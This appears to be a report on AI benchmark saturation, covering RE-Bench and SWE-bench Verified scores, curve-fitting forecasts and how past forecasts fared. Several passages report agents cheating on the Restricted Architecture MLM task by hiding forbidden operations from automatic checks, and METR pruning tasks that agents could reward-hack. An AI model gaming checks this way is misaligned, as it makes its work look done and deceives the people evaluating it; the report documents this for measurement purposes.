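Retrying helps a lot when results vary from one attempt to the next. If an agent has a probability *p* of finding a particular trick in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts finds it is

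1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

An agent that finds a trick in 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of finding it at least once in 16 attempts. People also benefit from repeated attempts. If every expert attempt had a 24% chance of matching the reference solution, the best of four would match it 67% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because some tasks are harder than others, but part of the experts' lead at 32 hours must come from having four tries instead of one.

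Best-of-*k* also needs a score to choose by. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't tell which of its attempts is best, so Google averages the attempts' scores for that task and uses best-of-*k* for its other RE-Bench results.

Agents led at two hours but lost at 32, and speed explains much of the early lead. An agent reads the code in seconds and starts trying standard improvements while a person is still getting familiar with the code. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at METR's tasks. Although these tasks need little background knowledge, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a port.

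People gained more from extra hours because they could build on what they had learned, which the agents of the time often couldn't do. In failed runs across METR's wider task collection, Kwa and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 runs, and that OpenAI's o1 gave up too early in 16 of 32. For agents like these, several short attempts were often a better use of the available time than one long attempt. But each new attempt starts from the original code, without anything the agent learned in earlier ones, so even sixteen two-hour attempts won't produce a solution that takes six hours of accumulated work.

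### Scores since 2024

According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2024, at 0.61. A year later, the best score was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These numbers are not fully comparable because Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers only five of the seven tasks. Google left out the GPT-2 chatbot and the Rust contest because they need internet access. Those two are graded by the percentage of wins or solved problems, while the remaining five measure running time or loss. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored zero on both missing tasks, its score would fall from 1.13 to 0.81. Even under that very pessimistic assumption, the score would still be higher than at the end of 2024.

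Epoch AI also reports a different score for Gemini 3 Pro (1.13) than Google DeepMind does in its February comparison (1.04), and neither organization explains the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27 comes from its Deep Think mode, which uses more computation on each problem, so some of the gain over Gemini 3 Pro may come from that.

For each task, Google made 24 runs of up to two hours each with METR's scaffold. It then repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs, took the best score in each sample, and used the spread of those scores as the margin of error. This method estimates what an agent would achieve in 32 hours split into 16 attempts. The closest human comparison is the best of four eight-hour attempts, also 32 hours in total, rather than a typical expert's single eight-hour attempt.

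The progress was also uneven, and the average rose because of big gains on two tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three tasks.

Restricted Architecture MLM, one of the five tasks Google kept, bans exponentiation and division. Ordinary language models use both in almost every layer, so the agent has to come up with an unusual design. Kwa and colleagues report that agents sometimes use the forbidden operations anyway, in a roundabout way that an automatic check can't catch. METR kept the task because this cheating didn't meaningfully affect its results. That was in early 2025, when even the best models rarely succeeded on RE-Bench, so few successes could have come from cheating.

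### What METR's run logs show

METR also uses RE-Bench to estimate the length of tasks that agents can complete, which requires classifying every run as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues counted a run as a success if it reached the average score of people who had worked on the same task for seven to nine hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task.

METR has published its run logs, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, an entry in the same catalogue that lists SWE-bench Verified, shows the share of successful runs for each model:

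| Model | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 |
| Grok 4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5 | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.0 |
| o3 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 |

These percentages are much harder to achieve than a good best-of-*k* score because they count every run, not only the best, so Gemini 3 Pro can average more than 1 in Google's tests and still fail 65% of METR's runs. If each attempt had a 35% chance of matching the average expert, the best of 16 attempts would almost always match them.

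The threshold is very probably below 1 on the normalized scale, because only a quarter of expert attempts reached the reference solution. Opus 4.6 therefore matches an average expert's day of work almost every time, but the table doesn't show how far above that level it gets.

Stanford AIMS Lab gives no run counts. If its percentages are plain shares of successful runs, the smallest samples that fit are 39 runs for Opus 4.6 (38 successes, or 97.44%) and 45 runs for Opus 4.5 (28 successes, or 62.22%). With samples of that size, the 95% confidence interval is about 87% to just under 100% for Opus 4.6 and 48% to 75% for Opus 4.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the jump between the two models, which were released three months apart. The true intervals are somewhat wider because all the runs share the same seven tasks.

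Rule-breaking is harder to exclude, because it is unclear from the catalogue entry whether a run that used forbidden operations counts as a success. But this loophole affects only one of the seven tasks, Restricted Architecture MLM. If the runs are evenly spread across tasks and every Opus 4.6 success on that task came from cheating, its success rate would fall to about 83%, still far above that of Opus 4.5. Closing that gap would require undetected cheating on several tasks.

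OpenAI's models did not improve from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than either, although newer OpenAI models scored higher on SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded less often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Small samples could explain some of this. METR's scaffold may also suit some models better than others, or METR may have marked cheating runs as failures, which would lower the scores of the models that cheat most. The catalogue entry doesn't include enough detail to choose between these explanations, so a ten-point difference between models in the middle of the table is weak evidence that one is better.

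Epoch AI suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.13 if someone had tested them in the same way. In METR's logs, Opus 4.5 succeeded in nearly twice as many runs as Gemini 3 Pro, so Epoch AI was probably right about that model. GPT-5.2 only tied with Gemini 3 Pro.

### Is RE-Bench saturated?

If saturation means passing the human level, RE-Bench is saturated. In METR's logs, Opus 4.6 reaches the average eight-hour human score in nearly every run. This is stronger evidence than Google's averages, which depend on giving the agent 16 attempts.

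RE-Bench has not clearly reached its ceiling, although nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who forecast agents' scores on several benchmarks, put it at 1.67, the average of the highest scores that RE-Bench's creators thought possible on each task. Epoch AI gets 1.82 by averaging seven such maximums (1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.8 and 1.48). Both figures supposedly summarise the creators' estimates, but I can't find an adjustment that reconciles them.

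The maximum average score for Google's results also depends on which two of the seven tasks are missing. Epoch AI lists the seven maximums without naming the tasks, so the maximum average over five of them could be anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27 is below that range. Models released since February 2026 may have come closer to the maximum.

These maximums are also only educated guesses. For the two tasks that measure running time, the limit depends on the hardware's speed and the programmer's skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 1.60 on Optimize LLM Foundry is already higher than three of the seven maximums on Epoch AI's list. If one of those three is for that task, the model has exceeded the estimated maximum. The two tasks scored as percentages have fixed limits, since nobody can win more than 100% of comparisons or solve more than 175 of 175 problems, but Google left those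 two tasks out.

Whether RE-Bench still separates better systems from worse ones depends on the scoring. METR's pass-or-fail version has almost no room left at the top, so even a model much stronger than Opus 4.6 could gain less than three points. The first and fifth models are still 59 points apart, but with only seven tasks, a gap must reach 62 points to count as real by Akhtar and colleagues' cautious formula, or 38 by the ordinary one. The normalized score has more room at the top, so a developer who wants to compare the newest models on RE-Bench would do better to use that.

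Google still uses the normalized score as a warning that models may be getting close to fully automating the work of any of its teams that improve AI. It has set an alert threshold on RE-Bench well before that point, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1.27, remained below that threshold. Google evidently doesn't think that a model that beats an expert's solution to these tasks can necessarily replace the expert. Epoch AI gives a good reason for that view. The tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

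### Newer and harder tests

METR responded in its January 2026 revision by increasing the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). RE-Bench had supplied half of the original 14. METR also changed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or that agents could easily "reward-hack", meaning get a high score without doing the work. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the expanded collection "nearly saturated" and said that it needed even longer tasks.

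Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test that resembles Optimize LLM Foundry. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

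If that fourfold human improvement counted as 1 on a logarithmic scale like RE-Bench's, Opus 4 would score about 0.8 and Mythos Preview about 2.9. In eleven months, Claude's result rose from slightly below what a person achieves in a day of work to the equivalent of nearly three fourfold improvements multiplied together.

Anthropic warns against taking the 52-fold speed-up at face value. It depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and it doesn't mean that real training runs got 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, since they all started from the same code. But Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own models and hasn't published the code, so outsiders can't check whether the fastest versions rely on a weakness in the correctness checks. The result fits METR's logs, where Claude models also improved very quickly over the same period.

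Agents have also improved at reproducing published research. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning they scored close to 100%. Scores are lower on SciCode, which tests programming for scientific research. The best score in Google DeepMind's February 2026 comparison was 59%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

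Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a much larger project with a numerical score. They worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The scale works like RE-Bench's, with 0% set at the weak supervisor's own performance and 100% at the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, designing every experiment themselves and sharing their findings with one another.

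The agents had far more time, however. They worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, while two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in about 80 hours. In METR's 2024 comparison, people gained more than agents from extra time, and nobody knows what the two researchers would have achieved with ten times as many hours. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

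## How is a benchmark score extrapolated, and what does the answer depend on?

Forecasters usually extrapolate a benchmark score by fitting an S-shaped curve to past results and reading off when the curve reaches a target score. That date depends heavily on factors that past scores often can't determine, above all the score at which the curve levels off and how much work goes into the scaffold.

### The logistic curve

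A score can't fall below zero or rise above the ceiling, so a straight line eventually gives an impossible value. A logistic curve avoids this. It rises slowly while nearly all tasks are too hard for current models, quickly while each improvement brings many tasks within reach, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. Its formula is

score = L / (1 + exp(−(a·t + b))),

where L is the ceiling, t is the date, a sets the speed and b moves the whole curve earlier or later. The curve is steepest where the score is half of L.

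To fit the curve, forecasters turn it into a straight line. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and rearranging gives

exp(−(a·t + b)) = (L − score) / score.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and changing the sign gives

log(score / (L − score)) = a·t + b.

The right-hand side is a straight line in time with slope a. A forecaster who assumes a value for L can convert each past score with the left-hand side, fit a line to the results and extend it. Equal steps on the converted scale take equal time, but they can be very different in percentage points. If L is 1, a step of 2.2 raises the score from 50% to 90%, and another step of 2.2 raises it only to 98.8%.

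### A worked example

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% in August 2025. With L = 1, the first score converts to log(0.332/0.668) = −0.70 and the second to log(0.745/0.255) = 1.07, so the line rises by 1.77 a year. A score of 90% converts to log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The line rises the remaining 1.13 in 0.64 years, or just under eight months.

If some tasks are faulty and nobody can pass them, L is lower and the answer changes:

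| Ceiling (L) | August 2024, converted | August 2025, converted | Rise per year | Months from August 2025 to 80% | Months from August 2025 to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −0.70 | 1.07 | 1.77 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.95 | −0.62 | 1.29 | 1.91 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.91 | −0.55 | 1.51 | 2.06 | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| 0.87 | −0.48 | 1.79 | 2.27 | 3.4 | Never |

The assumed ceiling hardly affects the forecast date for reaching 80%, which varies by less than six weeks across the table. But lowering the ceiling from 95% to 91%, which means 20 more impossible tasks out of 500, delays the date for 90% by seven months. A forecast of when a benchmark will reach a score close to its ceiling therefore depends largely on where the ceiling is assumed to be.

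The example is an illustration, not a forecast. A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the data can't show that the curve is wrong. The two models also used different scaffolds, so the rise in score reflects progress in both scaffolds and models.

The result depends heavily on which two scores the line passes through. A third model, OpenAI's o3, scored 71.7% in December 2024. A line with L = 1 through the GPT-4o and o3 scores reaches 90% in March 2025, while a line through the o3 and Opus 4.1 scores reaches it in late 2030. The original line, which ignores o3, came close to the actual result, since Anthropic reported 93.9% in April 2026. That was partly luck, because two months earlier the line was at 88% and the best published score was still about 81%.

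The forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A Gompertz curve is also S-shaped, but its steepest part comes earlier and it approaches the ceiling more gradually. With the same two scores and a ceiling of 100%, it reaches 90% after 9.3 months instead of 7.6. A straight line through the raw percentages reaches 90% after 4.5 months.

Past scores often can't show which shape is right. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve to the best score so far on five older benchmarks. He compared them using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the AIC was 25.9 for the logistic curve, 26.1 for the Gompertz curve and 27.0 for the straight line, which is close to a tie. The straight line fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks, even though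 it must eventually pass 100%. The best fit for HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, was a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104%.

Krakauer had only seven to ten record scores for each benchmark, and each S-shaped curve has four parameters. The straight line clearly failed on only one of the five benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond. Even there, the logistic and Gompertz curves fitted equally well.

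### Going through another measure

One way to get more data is to predict a measure that is available for more models, then convert it into the benchmark score. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods, each combining one of two inputs with one of three routes to the score. The input is either the model's release date or its training compute, the amount of computation used to train it. The first route fits the benchmark score directly to the input. The other two first predict either an Elo rating or a principal component, then convert it into the benchmark score.

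Elo ratings come from chess. For language models, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the ratings are set so that the difference between two models predicts how often each wins. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The first principal component of scores on several benchmarks is the weighted combination that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this component works as a rough measure of general ability.

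A two-step forecast by date first fits a line that predicts, say, the best Elo rating at a given time, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the benchmark score from that rating. The combined forecast is still a logistic curve in time. The first step can use every rated model, including those that nobody has run on the benchmark, which helps because new agent benchmarks have few results.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods by fitting them to older models and checking their predictions for newer ones. They used 38 models from a public leaderboard of open models. Predicting the principal component from the date, and then the score from the component, gave an error of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Elo instead of the component gave 0.095, and predicting the score from the date alone gave 0.125. They used Elo for their forecasts of agents, although it came second. Elo has the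 practical advantage that ratings exist for most well-known models, while the component requires every model to have taken the same tests.

The backtest supports two-step methods in general more than it supports either one, since a gap of 0.013 is small for 38 models. It also provides little direct evidence about agents, because the leaderboard's six tests cover tasks such as solving mathematics problems and following instructions, which the models answer without working through a software project in steps. An error of nine points corresponds to more time near the ceiling than in the middle of the curve. In the worked example with L = 1, the score takes more than five months to rise from 80% to 90%, but less than three to gain ten points around the midpoint.

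### Elicitation and the date

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2%. The difference comes from elicitation, the effort developers put into scaffolds, prompts and computing budget to get the best performance from a model.

The converted scale lets us express this difference as time. With L = 1, 33% becomes −0.71 and 62.2% becomes 0.50, a gap of 1.21. At the worked example's pace of 1.77 a year, the better scaffold raises the score as much as about eight months of progress would. By the same calculation, the custom scaffold that added about eight points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is equivalent to a little over two months of progress.

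Pimpale and colleagues therefore made separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and for the best available agents. Which forecast is more useful depends on the question. A fixed, simple scaffold makes models easier to compare and shows what someone gets without much effort. The record score is a better guide to what is possible, but it mixes gains from new models with gains from better scaffolds, and the scaffold gains may run out.

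The gap between record scores and scores with simple scaffolds may not stay constant. In the Center for AI Safety's tests on SWE-bench Pro, Codex added 25 points to GPT-5's score but only about four to the newer GPT-5.4's. If strong models generally need less help from a scaffold, scores with simple scaffolds will rise faster than the record and partly catch up. Adding eight months to the forecast date for the best agents would then give too late a date for the others.

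### When nobody knows the ceiling

SWE-bench scores can't go above 100%, which limits how wrong an assumed ceiling can be, but RE-Bench scores have no fixed maximum. The best-known attempt to extrapolate RE-Bench scores is part of AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the scenario's supporting documents, estimates when AI will be able to do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer. One of its two methods starts with the date when agents are expected to saturate RE-Bench, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as large codebases and working without feedback.

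Lifland and Jurkovic define saturation of RE-Bench as a score of 1.5, which they think is about what the best human expert would average. It would beat roughly 95% of the human attempts. At the time, the best agent scored about 0.6 with best-of-*k*, while the median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. These figures cover five of the seven tasks, a different five from those Google later used. They left out the Scaling Law Experiment because an agent can do well on it by luck, which best-of-*k* would reward, and Restricted Architecture MLM because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

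The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the record scores. They drew its ceiling at random from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25, rather than estimating it from the data. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted the saturation date by about half a year, which they considered a small change.

A computational physicist who checked the forecast's code objected that the forecasters had chosen the curve's upper end instead of estimating it from the data. The physicist copied the scores from the published graph and let a program choose the ceiling along with the other parameters. The best fit put RE-Bench almost at its maximum already. The physicist didn't believe this result either, because record scores from the early part of a logistic curve can't show where it will level off.

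The formula shows why. When the score is far below L, the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula is close to

score ≈ L·exp(a·t + b) = exp(a·t + b + log L).

Early in the curve, the ceiling L and b affect the score only through the sum ln L + b. Doubling L and lowering b by 0.69 gives almost the same early scores, so both curves fit the data about equally well. They separate only as the score gets closer to the halfway point. With a ceiling of 2.0, halfway on RE-Bench is 1.0, and the best agent was at 0.6. With so few points, a single low score near the end of the data can make a fitting program return a curve that is already levelling off.

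The physicist also criticised Lifland and Jurkovic's claim that the ceiling hardly matters. They had tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25, all above their target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, agents would never reach the target. The last row of the SWE-bench table shows the same effect. Lifland and Jurkovic later amended their text to say that the ceiling has little effect "within this range".

Lifland replied that it is reasonable to set the ceiling at the highest score one thinks is achievable. He argued that a fit that levels off at 0.5 deserves no weight, because the reference solutions already score 1.0 and there are good reasons to think much better ones exist. An estimated maximum is still a guess, but he considered it better than no fit at all.

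Lifland was right on this narrow point, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 later that year, more than twice the ceiling of the free fit. But he gave a reason only for using some outside estimate, which doesn't justify the one he and Jurkovic chose. Like Pimpale and colleagues, they averaged the creators' estimated maximums to 1.67, but they then centred their distribution on 2.0, which leaves only about a 9% chance that the ceiling is 1.67 or lower. The choice matters because going from 0.6 to 1.5 on the converted scale is a distance of 1.95 if the ceiling is 2.0 and 2.76 if it is 1.67. A lower ceiling also makes the fitted line slightly steeper, but this offsets only a small part of the extra distance.

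The simulation drew its saturation dates from ranges that each forecaster had chosen, with the fitted curve as only one consideration. Lifland defended adjusting the curve's results in this way, and in December 2025 a disclaimer on the document stated that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Judgement is hard to avoid when the data don't determine the ceiling, but readers need to know which numbers come from it, because the extrapolated part of a curve drawn through real scores also looks like evidence.

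Instead of extrapolating a curve, a forecaster could look at what kinds of benchmarks have saturated before. Akhtar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their collection of benchmarks and found that a benchmark's age and number of tasks had the most consistent relationship with saturation. Task format had no strong effect. Given one saturated and one unsaturated benchmark, the model identifies the saturated one about 98% of the time. The model can help check a forecast that a new benchmark will last for many years. But telling saturated benchmarks from unsaturated ones is much easier than predicting a saturation date, and the model doesn't account for how fast scores are rising.

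### Combined capability indices

A more ambitious solution is to put many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. Each model m gets a capability C and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, so that

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small improvement in capability takes models from failing most of them to passing most of them.

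The researchers fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model took every test, but the tests they took overlapped enough to place them all on one scale. For example, a 2019 model that fails every hard new benchmark can be compared with a 2025 model that aces every old one, because models in between took both kinds of test. The method doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

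If capability rises linearly with time, C = c·t + d, substituting this into the formula gives a logistic curve in time with a = α·c. The curve has the same form as before, but the pace now comes from all 38 benchmarks instead of a few record scores on one.

SWE-bench Verified illustrates the two steps. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. The models' scores of 33.2% and 74.9% imply a slope of 2.04 and a difficulty of 2.11. A score of 90% then requires a capability of 3.19, which is 0.54 above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, that takes about twelve months from GPT-5's release in August 2025, compared with eight in the first example. The answer differs because models improved faster between GPT-4o and GPT-5 than over the whole period. This calculation also relies on two models with different scaffolds. The index helps estimate the pace of improvement but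 not the number of broken tasks, so the ceiling of 100% is still an assumption.

Ho and colleagues also checked what their method would have predicted in September 2024, and found that a straight line fitted to capabilities up to then would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. They chose this date as a hard case because it falls just before OpenAI released o1 and other developers followed with their own reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they let the line's slope change once, the best fit had capability rising by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. At the faster pace, the SWE-bench example reaches 90% after about nine months instead of twelve. However, in simulated data without any acceleration, their detection method still reported one 38% of the time on average.

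The index predicts SWE-bench Verified scores that are too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on coding than other developers do. An earlier Epoch AI analysis they cite found that one number captures most of the differences between models, and a second captures a pattern, typical of Claude models, of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics. Claude models have often held the record on SWE-bench Verified, so a projection from general capability will tend to predict record scores later than they occur. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better where such specialisation matters.

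A single number may also describe models less well than it used to. When Krakauer calculated principal components for different periods, the first component explained 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. If the change is real, it weakens both the index and the principal-component method of Pimpale and colleagues, because progress on one kind of task would be less useful for predicting progress on another. But the later figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer cautions is too few to confirm the change.

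*Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results from many benchmarks, allows narrower scales. It records whether an agent succeeded on each task, so the researchers could estimate a difficulty for every task instead of one for each benchmark. For each model and benchmark, they kept only the scaffold with the highest success rate, which reduces the chance that a model looks weak because of poor elicitation. Their ranking of models is close to Epoch's, with a rank correlation of 0.84 overall and 0.85 for programming tasks alone (1 would mean an identical order).

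The task-level detail is the most promising part for forecasting. A task that strong models keep failing, while they pass others that seem just as hard, may well be broken. Counting such tasks would let forecasters estimate the benchmark's ceiling without guessing where a curve will level off. The agreement with Epoch's index shows that the two scales rank models similarly, but it doesn't test whether either one predicts future scores.

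### The best attainable score for a given amount of compute

Scores rise over time because developers use more computation and better methods. Fitting scores against training compute, rather than date, is an attempt to separate the two. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of training compute. They used results from about 7,000 open models on the six leaderboard tests that Pimpale and colleagues had used for their backtest.

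Models trained with the same compute can score very differently, depending on how their developers refined them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic curve that 98% of models should fall below, rather than an ordinary curve through the middle of the scores. The fitting procedure penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it, which pushes the curve up towards the best results. They didn't use only the best score at each level of compute, because a few unusual models would then determine the whole curve.

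They divided the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on those from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. For these tests, computation mattered far more than the passage of time. The curve failed on difficult mathematics problems, where newer models kept scoring above the limit estimated from older ones. For models with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the best attainable score on the mathematics test rose from about 3% to 94% across the four periods. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test, it rose from 15% to 52%.

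A curve may level off because models of a certain size have reached their limit with current methods. A new method can then raise the limit without any increase in computation, and a fit of scores against dates can't reveal this possibility. Coding probably resembles mathematics more than general knowledge in this respect, because a program can check the answers in both, which gives developers a verifiable reward to train on. This is an inference from the results of Zhang and colleagues, who didn't test any agent benchmark.

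The method also has practical limits for predicting dates. Zhang and colleagues tested their curves only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the results don't show how well a curve predicts the scores of much larger models. Predicting a date also requires forecasting how much compute developers will use, and the companies with the best coding agents often don't publish that figure even for their existing models.

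## When were the benchmarks expected to saturate, and were the forecasts right?

Most forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach 85% to 95% by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 80.9%, and the top score passed 90% in April 2026. Some forecasts for RE-Bench were too high and others were too low. The most ambitious, which predicted a normalized score of 1.5 during 2026, is still undecided.

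These forecasters predicted either when the best score would pass a chosen threshold or what it would be on a chosen date. None of them predicted saturation in the statistical sense that Akhtar and colleagues use.

### Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to solve 87% of the tasks by January 2026 and to pass 90% around March. They also forecast 54% for agents in a simple scaffold, but that forecast can't be checked against the record scores. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the best agents would reach 85% sooner, by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later checked this prediction in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

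The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people in the winter of 2024–25, asking them to forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The respondents expected rapid progress. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers, notes that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Smaller groups made forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict events and earn points for accuracy. Its users estimated dates in *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) and *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024). A Harvard student group on AI safety set its own question there, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025). Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, bet on the same outcome in *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*

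| Forecast made | Forecaster | Prediction | Range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From August 2024 | Metaculus, 11 people | 75% on 2 August 2025 | 19 March 2025 to 24 May 2026 | 12 June 2025, according to Metaculus |
| From September 2024 | Metaculus, 13 people | 90% on 21 September 2025 | 28 March 2025 to 24 July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey, median | 88% at the end of 2025 | | 80.9% |
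| February 2025 | Harvard group on Metaculus, 10 people | 94.2% at the end of 2025 | 90.5% to 96.9% | 80.9% |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | 87% by January 2026 | | 80.9% |
| February 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues | 90% around March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 | 85% by mid-2025 | | 74.5% |
| Autumn 2025 | Manifold | 85.4% at the end of 2025 | | 80.9% |

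Each Metaculus range runs from the lower to the upper quartile, so the forecasters gave the outcome a 50% chance of falling inside it.

Models reached 90% in 2026. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, about a month after the central date of Pimpale and colleagues and more than six months after the Metaculus median. April is within both forecasts' ranges. The score is self-reported, and memorised solutions may have contributed to it. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher*, a market with only eight traders, put an 82% chance on 2026 as the year a model would reach 95%. Anthropic reported 95.5% for Mythos 5 in June.

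Pimpale and colleagues' forecast was six points too high for January but only a month early for the 90% date. At the pace in the last section's worked example, 1.77 a year on the converted scale with a ceiling of 100%, a score takes about three months to rise from 80.9% to 87%, so the record was about three months behind the forecast in January. In April, Mythos Preview put it more than two months ahead. Record scores jump when companies publish new models, so a smooth curve can be wrong on most dates and still estimate well when the record will pass a threshold.

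AI 2027's prediction was less accurate. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but by August the best score was only 74.5%. In early 2026, before Mythos Preview, the AI Futures Project called this surprisingly slow and estimated that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The record has since passed 85%, about nine months later than predicted.

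The two Metaculus medians are only seven weeks apart. If the same people had given both answers, they would have expected scores to rise from 75% to 90% in less than two months, whereas the worked example's curve takes more than seven months. Different small groups answered the questions at different times, so this isn't a contradiction. The short gap does fit a belief that Epoch AI found was common among the survey's respondents, that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores start climbing fast.

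Forecasts made close to the deadline naturally look better. Metaculus also hosted the AI Digest survey's SWE-bench question, and the last estimate there was 81.8%, less than a point too high. For an earlier Metaculus question about the best score before 2025, *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), the forecast was 30.9% and the result was 29.38%. The lower quartile, 29.44%, was almost exactly the result, which suggests that forecasters already knew the record and were only guessing whether anyone would beat it. But even in autumn 2025, when most of the year's results were known, traders on Manifold gave a 54% chance to a final score between 85% and 95%, and only 37% to the range that turned out to be right.

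### How many attempts count?

Metaculus resolved the 75% question with the date 12 June 2025, but the AI Futures Project counts Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%, scored in August, as the best result of mid-2025. Metaculus must have accepted a score that the AI Futures Project left out. That score may have come from a system with a more elaborate scaffold, since a scaffold that makes several attempts and submits the most promising one can outscore the same model making a single attempt.

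Pass@*k* is more generous than single-attempt scoring because it counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts passes the hidden tests. Suppose an agent always solves 350 of the 500 tasks, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 in half of its attempts. With one attempt per task, it averages 80%. With five attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving each of the uncertain tasks at least once, so its pass@5 score is 89%. The agent would exceed the AI Digest survey's 88% forecast under pass@5 but fall 8 points short of it with one attempt per task.

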